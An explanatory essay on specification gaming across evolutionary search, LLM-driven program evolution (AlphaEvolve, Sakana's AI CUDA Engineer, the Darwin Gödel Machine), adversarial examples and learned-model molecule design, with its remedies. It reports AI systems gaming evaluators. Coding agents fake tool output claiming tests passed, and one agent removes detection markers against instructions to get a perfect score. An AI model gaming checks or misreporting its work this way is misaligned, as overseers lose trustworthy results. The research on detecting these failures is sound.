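In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he rewarded average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. As Lehman and colleagues describe, the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into speed. Some somersaulted to travel further. Sims solved this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

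A later attempt to evolve jumping shows that such a correction can fail too. Peter Krcah first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced a tall tower that didn't move. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures' scores rose nearly tenfold, but they weren't jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

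Bird and Layzell describe a similar problem with real electronics. Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at 25 kHz and used ten transistors but no capacitors, which normally supply the timing. Oscillation rarely arises by chance in a network of transistors, so when he rewarded only its frequency and strength, the search had nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded any strong output signal, even noise.

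Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They picked up radio waves from computers in the laboratory, with metal tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial, and amplified them. Each test took only about two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well. Other circuits relied on equipment in the room. One worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and some needed the oscilloscope that was measuring them because it gave them a path to ground.

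GenProg repairs computer programs by evolving changes to their code. Its fitness function counts how many tests the changed program passes. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, recalls a trial at MIT Lincoln Laboratory on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was sorted. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

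Weimer lists several more. One set of tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg's version deleted the file and produced no output. A web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users, and the repair removed that function. The server had only five tests, and none used the function. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. Weimer now suggests checking whether an empty program could pass a test before relying on that test.

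Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves inside a computer and compete with one another. Organisms that perform certain calculations run faster and therefore make more copies. Ofria wanted to study how the organisms cope with frequent mutations, so he had to keep them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

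Copying rates stayed level at first, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants stopped copying whenever they received them. They passed the test and copied quickly elsewhere. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, which helped but did not stop the rise. Some organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. An organism that did so half of the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and often copied faster afterwards. The problem ended only when Ofria monitored copying rates in the normal environment and deleted any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

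### What went wrong in each case

Selection can produce such results without intention. In Ofria's case, mutations occurred at random, and the test deleted the fast copiers it could detect and left the rest to multiply. The cases differ in where the unexpected advantage came from. The table adds three more from Lehman and colleagues.

| Case | What selection favoured | What evolved | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
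| Sims's walkers | Average speed over the ground | Tall creatures that fell over | Flawed measure |
| Layzell's oscillators | A strong signal near 25 kHz | An amplifier for radio waves | Flawed measure |
| GenProg's sorting repair | Output in sorted order | A program that returned an empty list | Flawed measure |
| Ofria's organisms | Slow copying in a test environment | Organisms that copied slowly only there | Flawed measure |
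| Sims's swimmers | Swimming speed | Fast twitching that exploited errors in the simulated physics | Flawed simulator |
| Brakes for aircraft landing on a ship | Low stress on plane and pilot | A force so large that the computer recorded it as zero | Flawed simulator |
| Thompson's circuit | Different outputs for two tones | A working circuit that used unconnected cells | Real but unforeseen |
| Six-legged robot | Speed without the feet touching the ground | A robot that walked on its elbows | Real but unforeseen |

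The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More accurate simulated physics stopped the swimmers from twitching, but it would not have stopped Sims's walkers from growing tall and falling over, because a real tower would fall too. Testing on real hardware removes simulator errors, but the evolved solutions can then depend on other things in the room, such as radio waves or a soldering iron.

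Some cases could belong to more than one type. Ofria's test environment was a poor copy of the normal one, so it could also be called a flawed simulator. Thompson's circuit counts as a success because he wanted to see what evolution could do with one chip. For a manufacturer who needed a million working copies, it would be a failure, and the measure would be at fault because it tested only one chip.

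### Whether anecdotes can show how common this is

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for stories, received 90 submissions, and selected 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so the collection doesn't show how common these failures are. People are also more likely to remember and send in strange results, and Lehman and colleagues then chose among those, so the published cases are probably odder than the typical failure.

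Surprises are also underreported, because researchers who find that their creatures are falling over usually correct the fitness function, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what people meant to reward and what they did reward. They conclude that surprises are "common, rather than a rare exception". The collection can't establish this, though it may well be true, and they suggest surveying researchers to measure how often surprises occur.

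The stories do show that the problem occurs across different laboratories and kinds of task. Lens designers got a lens more than 20 metres thick, and physicists looking for stable arrangements of carbon got one with all the atoms at the same point. Such cases show that a sensible-looking measure can fail even when an expert wrote it.

Measuring how often a search exploits its tests requires checking all its results, as Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) did for GenProg. Its developers had reported repairs, or patches, for 55 of 105 defects in large programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* found that for 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches gave the right output even on the inputs used in the tests. Some tests had checked only whether the program reported that it had finished without an error. The other 18 defects had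 patches that gave the right output on the test inputs, but only two of these defects had a correct patch.

Of the 110 patches that gave the right test outputs, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion of functionality. To see how much the evolutionary search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, and three of these patches were correct, a slightly better result than GenProg's. Part of the reason is that most of the defects made only one test fail. A faulty program and a repaired one then differ by a single point of fitness, and fitness does not rise as the search gets closer to a repair.

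These figures come from one system and one set of defects, and 36 of the 105 defects were deliberate changes to the programs rather than real bugs. The figures also predate much of the progress in the field. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom developed GenProg, now value it mainly for showing that automatic repair of real programs was possible at all (*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, 2025). The rate was much better in Layzell's experiment, where half of the runs produced real oscillators.

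The rate probably depends heavily on what the search space contains. Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, using tests that exposed the wrong patches, and it found no patches. Another repair system could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space. GenProg therefore had few or no correct repairs to find for most defects, while a single deletion was often enough to pass weak tests.

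## Program evolution driven by language models

GenProg edited programs at random, and random edits seldom improve a program. A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose edits that are much more likely to work, including ones that rewrite hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model this way. AlphaEvolve and similar systems have produced new results in mathematics, but they have also exploited many faults in the code that scores their programs.

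### The AlphaEvolve loop

To start a run, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects parents from its population of programs, mostly ones with high scores.
2. It puts the parents' code into a prompt with the description of the problem, and a language model writes an edited version.
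3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve adds the program to the population, where a high score makes it a likely parent.

Many systems of this kind divide the population into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. This makes it harder for one early success to take over the whole search.

A common test problem is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that the circles fit without overlapping and adds up the radii. The best packing by human mathematicians scored 2.634, and AlphaEvolve's scored 2.6358.

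Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, mostly evolved programs that search for a solution, rather than programs that contain one. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best solution it finds. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. A run with a thousand programs may compare a billion solutions, so the optimisation pressure is much greater than the number of programs suggests.

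AlphaEvolve was tested on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. One improvement was on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. Mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be, and AlphaEvolve found slightly smaller ones in three, four and five dimensions. In three dimensions, an AI system called Deep Think proved a formula for the size of the new sets, and another, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The proof covered every grid size of the relevant kind, while the evaluator had tested only some.

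Some high scores came from exploiting loopholes in the evaluator, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check it at only finitely many points. A search can then find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them.

Terence Tao, a co-author of the study, described the team's remedies in a blog post in November 2025. They used exact arithmetic, or arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds, so that rounding errors could not inflate a score. Where a measurement was uncertain, they scored the worst case. One problem asks for the largest sofa that can move around a corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments could miss it passing through a wall in between. So the team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably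 stayed inside the corridor throughout, and AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known shape. These remedies make a measurement accurate, but they can't correct for a requirement that the evaluator's author forgot to include.

### Programs that interfered with the measurement

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system evolves kernels, small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana reported that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

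Outside programmers soon tested the published kernels. One with a reported 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than PyTorch's version. The evaluator had computed the correct answer first and left it in the chip's memory, then compared each kernel's output with it. If a kernel's output was assigned to the same block of memory, the kernel could do almost no work and still appear to return the right answer. Within days, Sakana acknowledged that the system had avoided the correctness check in some cases. Sakana tightened the evaluator and began revising its results.

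The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana and the University of British Columbia presented in May 2025, evolves coding agents that edit their own code. The agents sometimes produced text that looked like a tool's output, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running the tool. The researchers asked the system to fix this fault and scored the results with a detector that relied on special markers the agent's code logged when it used a tool. Some versions reduced the fault. Another removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and got a perfect score because the detector had nothing left to flag.

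AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator, but the evaluator has to handle objects that the evolved program creates. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them found that the system had created a new type of list that defined length differently. The program was written in Python, where a type of object can define how the standard length function works on it. An evaluator that measures the length of such a list therefore runs code from the program it is evaluating.

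### Missing requirements

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in the key–value (KV) cache. The cache takes a lot of memory, so engineers write eviction policies, which are rules for which tokens' results to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. They scored each policy by how well a language model could still answer questions about long texts.

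Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88% of the tokens. This was suspiciously close to 95.7, the score with nothing discarded. The original code sorted the tokens so that the most useful came last, then kept only as many from the end as the memory budget allowed. A mutation had deleted the second step, so the policies kept every token. The evaluator had never counted them. Poudel and colleagues restored the missing step and tested the policies again:

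| Policy | Score with 88% of tokens discarded |
|---|---|
| No eviction, for comparison | 95.7 |
| Best policy from the project | 84.6 |
| Best existing method tested | 70.6 |
| First exploit, corrected | 68.2 |
| Second exploit, corrected | 27.0 |

In a longer run, the same kind of mutation displaced a real discovery. After 1,073 search steps, the best program scored 90.7 with 83% of tokens discarded, within about half a point of the project's best policy. By search step 1,264, a program from another line of descent had lost the same step from its code and scored 95.6, and the search did not keep the earlier program. Comments in the code marked the deleted step as off limits, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention this rule and its editing code did not enforce it.

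The evaluator for a widely used scheduling task had a similar gap. The task is to order 300 database transactions, in three groups of 100, so that they finish as soon as possible. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on this task. The highest-scoring program scheduled one transaction from each group, skipped the other 297, and scored 21,277. The best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386. The evaluator checked the schedule for repeated or invalid entries, but not for missing ones. GenProg's empty list had passed its sorting tests for much the same reason.

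Only two of that method's 40 runs found this exploit. A researcher would have had a 5% chance of encountering it in one run and a 15% chance in three.

### Selection on noise

An evaluator that is correct on average can still mislead a search. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and scored each by its errors on a validation set, which is made up of examples kept separate from the training data.

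Training starts from random weights, so the same design does better on some runs than on others. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in the scores came from selecting lucky runs. They reduced the noise by training each design several times. On separate test data, the final design lowered the weighted error rate from 3.5% to 2.5%, a smaller improvement than the validation scores had suggested.

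In another application, AlphaEvolve engaged in reward hacking. The metric counted a missing response from a model as a success, and AlphaEvolve sometimes produced inputs that stopped the model from responding. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that noise strongly affects searches for scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. The searches used competition mathematics problems from 2024, and the final test used problems from 2025. The winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the final test, while the accuracy of a simple majority vote over several answers fell by only about 5%. The winners also scored lower when Gideoni and colleagues retested them on the 2024 problems with more repetitions. This is the optimiser's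 curse, and retesting the most promising candidates reduces it. With retesting, plain sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

### How one inflated score spreads

If a procedure only compares finished candidates, a program with an exploit ranks first but doesn't change the other candidates. Evolution also creates new candidates from that program. A language model usually edits part of the parent and keeps the rest, so the offspring often inherit the exploit and the high score. Edits that remove the exploit lower the score, so the resulting programs are less likely to be selected.

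An exploit can spread quickly under the settings in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026). Each island holds at most five programs, and the search picks a parent from the top fifth by score 70% of the time and from the rest 30% of the time. On a full island the top fifth is a single program, so one exploit with an inflated score becomes the parent of 70% of new programs.

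If every child of an exploit inherits it and pushes out the lowest-scoring program, an island with one exploit fills with exploits after about five new programs on average. The chance of picking an exploit as the parent rises from 70% when the island has one to 92.5% when it has four. If only half of the children inherit the exploit, filling the island takes about ten new programs. The islands also copy their best programs to their neighbours every 50 programs.

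Oved, Pony and colleagues, who ran the scheduling experiment, examined the programs in their runs in a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score. The team had to drop three runs from the corrected comparison because all the top programs in each used the exploit.

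### Defences and their gaps

Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a critique agent, a language model that checks the evaluator for known kinds of loophole before a run. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it caught common problems, but new exploits still often emerged during the runs. The agent checks only the initial set-up, and the search may then write thousands of programs that nobody anticipated. The mathematicians therefore usually ran a short experiment, looked for suspicious results, corrected the evaluator and started again.

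Ishibashi and colleagues had a second agent inspect each new program and exclude suspected exploits from the pool of parents. On the circle-packing problem, this agent flagged 8% to 17% of the programs written by the stronger of two OpenAI models and none of those by the weaker one. They conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. This is plausible, but they compared only two models on one task, with two runs for each set-up.

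Ishibashi and colleagues also state that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but their own table does not support this. Without inspection, some programs scored above ten billion, which is impossible for a sum of radii in a small square. After the researchers removed every score above 3, the best remaining packing scored 2.63599. With inspection, the best packing scored 2.63599 in one set-up and 2.63110 in the other. The weaker model did worse with inspection in both set-ups. Inspection uses tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates, and in these runs the exploits did not prevent the search from finding good packings. A limit on scores works here because people know roughly which scores are possible. It would have missed the cache policies, because their scores of 95.6 were possible.

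Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimise, which helped them notice when improvements on the chosen score failed to carry over. But a separate measure can miss the same flaw as the evaluator. Poudel and colleagues based most of each policy's score on questions held out of the first stage of testing. The policies that discarded nothing did well on these too, because keeping the whole cache helps with any question. Counting the tokens in memory would have shown that they discarded nothing.

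Checking each requirement directly seems to be the most reliable remedy. Poudel and colleagues now reject any policy that keeps the wrong number of tokens, and Oved and colleagues reran the winning schedulers and counted the transactions. Such checks still depend on someone thinking of the right requirement. In another of Oved and colleagues' tasks, the program plans how to send data between computing centres as cheaply as possible. Some programs supplied false prices for the connections, which the evaluator used to calculate the cost. Rerunning the programs gave the same false cost, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the prices with those of the real network.

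### Comparison with plain sampling

Evolutionary systems have many parts, so researchers have tested whether they do better than plain sampling, which is best-of-n applied to programs. Earlier comparisons usually let both methods generate the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues found that this favours evolution, because its prompts contain earlier programs and so use more tokens. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample.

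The researchers compared three evolutionary methods with plain sampling at equal token cost, after removing the exploits they had found. The table gives the range of the three methods' score leads over plain sampling. They ran all five tasks with GPT-5 mini and also ran each task with one other model.

| Task | Lead with GPT-5 mini | Lead with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
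| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Sending data between computing centres | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling requests to language models | about 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The results with Gemini show that the size of the lead depends on the model as well as the task. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly levelled off. A small percentage can also matter. In circle packing, 4% of the score is about 0.1, while AlphaEvolve improved on the best human packing by about 0.002.

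Gideoni and colleagues used stronger models and spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's first report. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Sakana, with two simple methods. The first, independent sampling, did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second generated a batch of programs, showed the model a random selection of those that had run without errors, and asked for another batch. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six problems, although it never used scores to choose which programs to build on. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so chance may have affected individual results.

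If a search does equally well without selecting parents by score, most of its optimisation pressure must come from elsewhere. Some comes from picking the highest-scoring program at the end, some from numerical searches inside the programs, and some from the language model, whose proposals are already concentrated on sensible programs. Ishibashi and colleagues found that agents that could test and correct their own code scored 2.636 on circle packing with 452 programs. OpenEvolve scored 2.541 with 1,510 programs, using the same model and the same number of tokens. The agents had done part of the search before submitting a program, so the number of programs is again a poor measure of optimisation pressure.

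Results also depend heavily on how people set up the problem. On one of Gideoni and colleagues' nine problems, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. In the cache study, the best policy scored about 91.2 before evolution began and 91.4 afterwards, since Poudel and colleagues had already chosen its three main signals from earlier research. When Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that a better construction existed for one problem, it quickly found constructions that it had missed without the hint.

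Replacing evolution with best-of-n sampling would not make a faulty evaluator safe, because sampling also returns exploits with enough samples. But it keeps an exploit from spreading to other candidates, so a researcher who notices the exploit can discard it and take the next-best program.

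## Gradient ascent against a trained network

Evolutionary search tries changes without first calculating which will help, while gradient methods calculate the direction of improvement. That calculation can also find inputs on which a trained network is confidently wrong. Researchers first showed this with images, and it is a practical problem for chemists and engineers who use trained models to design molecules and materials.

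### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Training starts from a loss, an objective that measures a network's errors, so lower is better. The slope of the loss for a given weight is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little against its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. The slope is then 2(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.25, the first two steps are:

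1. At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6, so the weight rises by 0.25 × 6 to 1.5. The loss falls to 2.25.
2. At w = 1.5 the slope is −3, so the weight rises by 0.75 to 2.25. The loss falls to 0.56.

The steps get shorter as the curve flattens. A step size of 1.1 would have moved the weight to 6.6 in one step, where the loss is about 13, higher than at the start.

Measuring the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take billions of runs for a large network. Backpropagation computes them all with one forward pass and one backward pass. It uses the chain rule: if a affects b and b affects c, the slope of c with respect to a is the product of the two separate slopes.

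Take a tiny network that multiplies its input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output y. If x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, then h = 6 and y = 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4. The backward pass runs from the output to the input:

| Quantity | Calculation | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| y | 2 × (3 − 5) | −4 |
| w₂ | −4 × h | −24 |
| h | −4 × w₂ | −2 |
| w₁ | −2 × x | −4 |
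| x | −2 × w₁ | −6 |

Each row reuses a slope from an earlier row, so the method takes little compute even for billions of weights. Training needs only the slopes for w₁ and w₂. The last row shows how the error would change if the input changed.

### The panda and the gibbon

An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the slopes for the input. Moving the input up the slope of some score is gradient ascent. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough:

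altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, y is its correct label, θ is the set of weights and J is the loss. ∇ₓ J is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each number in the image. Taking the sign turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every number in the image moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", the network GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The change to each number in the image was about the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, and the two pictures look the same to people. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example.

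Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the number of inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per input, it rises by 7. If the score is the log-odds of a label, this raises a probability of 0.1% to about 52%.

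Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have a size of 0.01, random changes typically move the score by only about 0.02, more than 300 times less than an attack does. Testing a network on noisy pictures is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise also did little to protect a network. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked pictures of handwritten digits. Training with random noise left this figure between 86% and 91%, while training a larger version on attacked pictures cut it to 17.9%.

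Treating a network as a weighted sum is a simplification, because deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes between a picture and its adversarial version. The output followed many different linear formulas, but the explanation assumes only one. The explanation still shows how tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

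### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

The panda attack searches only for images close to a real photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved pictures from scratch, without restricting the search to images near a photograph. They used a network's confidence in a label as the fitness function and hoped to get recognisable objects.

An evolutionary search produced pictures resembling television static that a network trained on handwritten digits classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.6%, although 45 labels had a picture that scored at least 99%. When the search evolved regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations. Gradient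 ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

Many of these pictures contain a feature that distinguishes their label from the others. The "baseball" has red stitching on white and the "starfish" has orange on blue, but neither shows the object. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns only the boundaries between labels. The region it assigns to "starfish" can then be far larger than the region containing photographs of starfish, and the classifier gives high confidence to a picture deep inside its region even if the picture resembles no photograph. This is extremal Goodhart, because confidence had been a reasonable guide only for the kind of picture people had tested it on.

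Two remedies had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling pictures to the training data under a new "fooling" label and retrained the network. For digits this did not help, even after 15 rounds. For photographs, the median confidence of newly evolved pictures dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same pattern generator under the "fooling" label, so it had learned to detect the generator's style as much as the absence of an object. For the second remedy, they required pictures to fool the average of three networks. The search still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 labels.

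### Whether the networks are making a mistake

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy tends to learn to use these patterns, and an attacker changes the predicted label by adding the patterns of another class. This explanation disputed the usual view that adversarial examples expose faults in the network.

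To test this, the researchers altered photographs so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A picture that looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It did well, although nearly all its training labels looked wrong to a person. The only useful link between pictures and labels was in the faint patterns. This would also explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since they all learn from the same patterns.

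The journal *Distill* published replies from several research groups. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical groups could not refute the experiment, and they largely replicated and extended it. One reply showed that adversarial examples can be constructed that carry no useful pattern, so some are plain faults. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the patterns are, on the grounds that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn by means other than predicting labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a third cause, which is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with one another.

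Both main positions seem partly right, and the choice between them matters less for optimisation than it may appear. Even if a faint pattern predicts gibbons in ordinary photographs, adding it to a picture of a panda doesn't produce a gibbon. This is causal Goodhart, where acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal.

Defences have improved but remain incomplete, as they do for KataGo. In 2024, the leading network on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, misclassified about 6% of a standard set of small photographs. It misclassified about 26% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

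### Designing molecules with a learned model

Making and testing a new molecule is slow and expensive. Chemists therefore train a model on past measurements and search for molecules that it rates highly, which amounts to optimising against a trained model with no hostile attacker involved. (Reward models raise the same problem for language models.)

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for a way to detect when such a search exploits its model's errors. They took known molecules for each of three proteins and split them into two halves. They then trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active against the protein:

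- The first learned from one half, and its score guided the search.
- The second learned from the same half but with different random choices in training.
- The third learned from the other half.

The last two had no influence on the search, so they served as controls. If the search had found active molecules, all three scores should have risen together. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports that the guiding score rose above both controls for every protein and all three search methods. The third classifier's score sometimes fell while the guiding score rose. Many of the highest-scoring molecules contained highly reactive groups or chains of atoms that nobody could feasibly make. This problem is not limited to gradient ascent, because the classifiers were random forests, collections of decision trees that vote, and these have no gradient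 to follow.

Renz and colleagues built a deliberately useless generator called AddCarbon, which copies a molecule from the training data and inserts one carbon atom. On a standard benchmark, it scored 100% for validity, 99.9% for uniqueness and 100% for novelty. It got full marks for novelty because the test only checked for exact copies.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap between the scores but explained it differently. The data sets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, of which 40 to 140 were active. Among molecules that no classifier had seen, the first and third classifiers already differed by about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in their scores for the highest-scoring ones. For one protein, molecules that the first classifier scored at 0.5 to 0.6 got less than 0.2 from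 the third. The control scores during the search were no lower than expected from this disagreement. The gap nearly disappeared in two tasks where the classifiers agreed beforehand and the search started from molecules like those in the training data.

The search may therefore not have needed to find any strange region of chemistry. If a model's top scores are partly luck, choosing the top scorers selects for luck, as in the optimiser's curse. Under either explanation, a chemist who trusted the guiding score would be disappointed. Agreement between classifiers doesn't prove that a molecule is good either, since Langevin and colleagues still got molecules that were useless as drugs in the two tasks where the scores agreed.

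### Training a model to be pessimistic

If the danger lies in overestimates, one remedy is to train the model to avoid them where a search is likely to go. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this by attacking the model during its own training. They start from a known design, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the model's prediction, and penalise the model for rating the resulting design highly. The loss is

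½ × (average squared error on the data) + α × (average prediction for the attacked designs − average prediction for the data)

The number α sets the degree of pessimism. If it is too small, the overestimates remain, and if it is too large, no new design looks better than the known ones. The final search starts from the best known design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training has made the model's estimates pessimistic.

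They compared this with several other methods, including plain gradient ascent on an ordinary model. The table shows the results of plain ascent on their seven tasks. Higher scores are better, and each result is the best of 128 proposed designs.

| Task | Best known design | Plain gradient ascent | Source of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an "ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | Simulator |
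| Body of a D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | Simulator |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | Simulator |
| DNA that binds to a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | Measurements |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | Another trained model |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | Another trained model |
| DNA that affects protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | Another trained model |

Plain ascent failed badly on the ant robot, where the best of its 128 designs scored about half as much as a design already in the data. But it improved on the best known design in five of the seven tasks. Three of those five results are less certain, because the final score came from another trained model, which may share some errors with the model that ascent optimised against.

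The conservative model was the only method that beat the best known design on every task. Its average normalised score was 0.985, against 0.750 for plain ascent. The next best method, gradient ascent on the average prediction of several models, is much simpler and scored 0.852. Pessimism can also lower performance, as on the DNA-binding task, where the conservative model scored 0.945, slightly less than plain ascent.

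### Whether model errors still limit design

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error in design from fixed data. A model needs to be accurate for the best designs, but past data usually contain few or none of them.

Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, searched for cancer drugs with three predictive models, one each for activity, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes. Without any restriction, the predicted values rose while the molecules drifted far from the training data and from known drugs of this type. The researchers then gave zero reward to any molecule too unlike the training data, as measured by Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural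 features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. An outer search automatically set the minimum similarity to the nearest training molecule at 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane crossing. The resulting molecules had high predicted values and included an approved drug. However, such limits also exclude any good molecule that is unlike everything chemists have measured.

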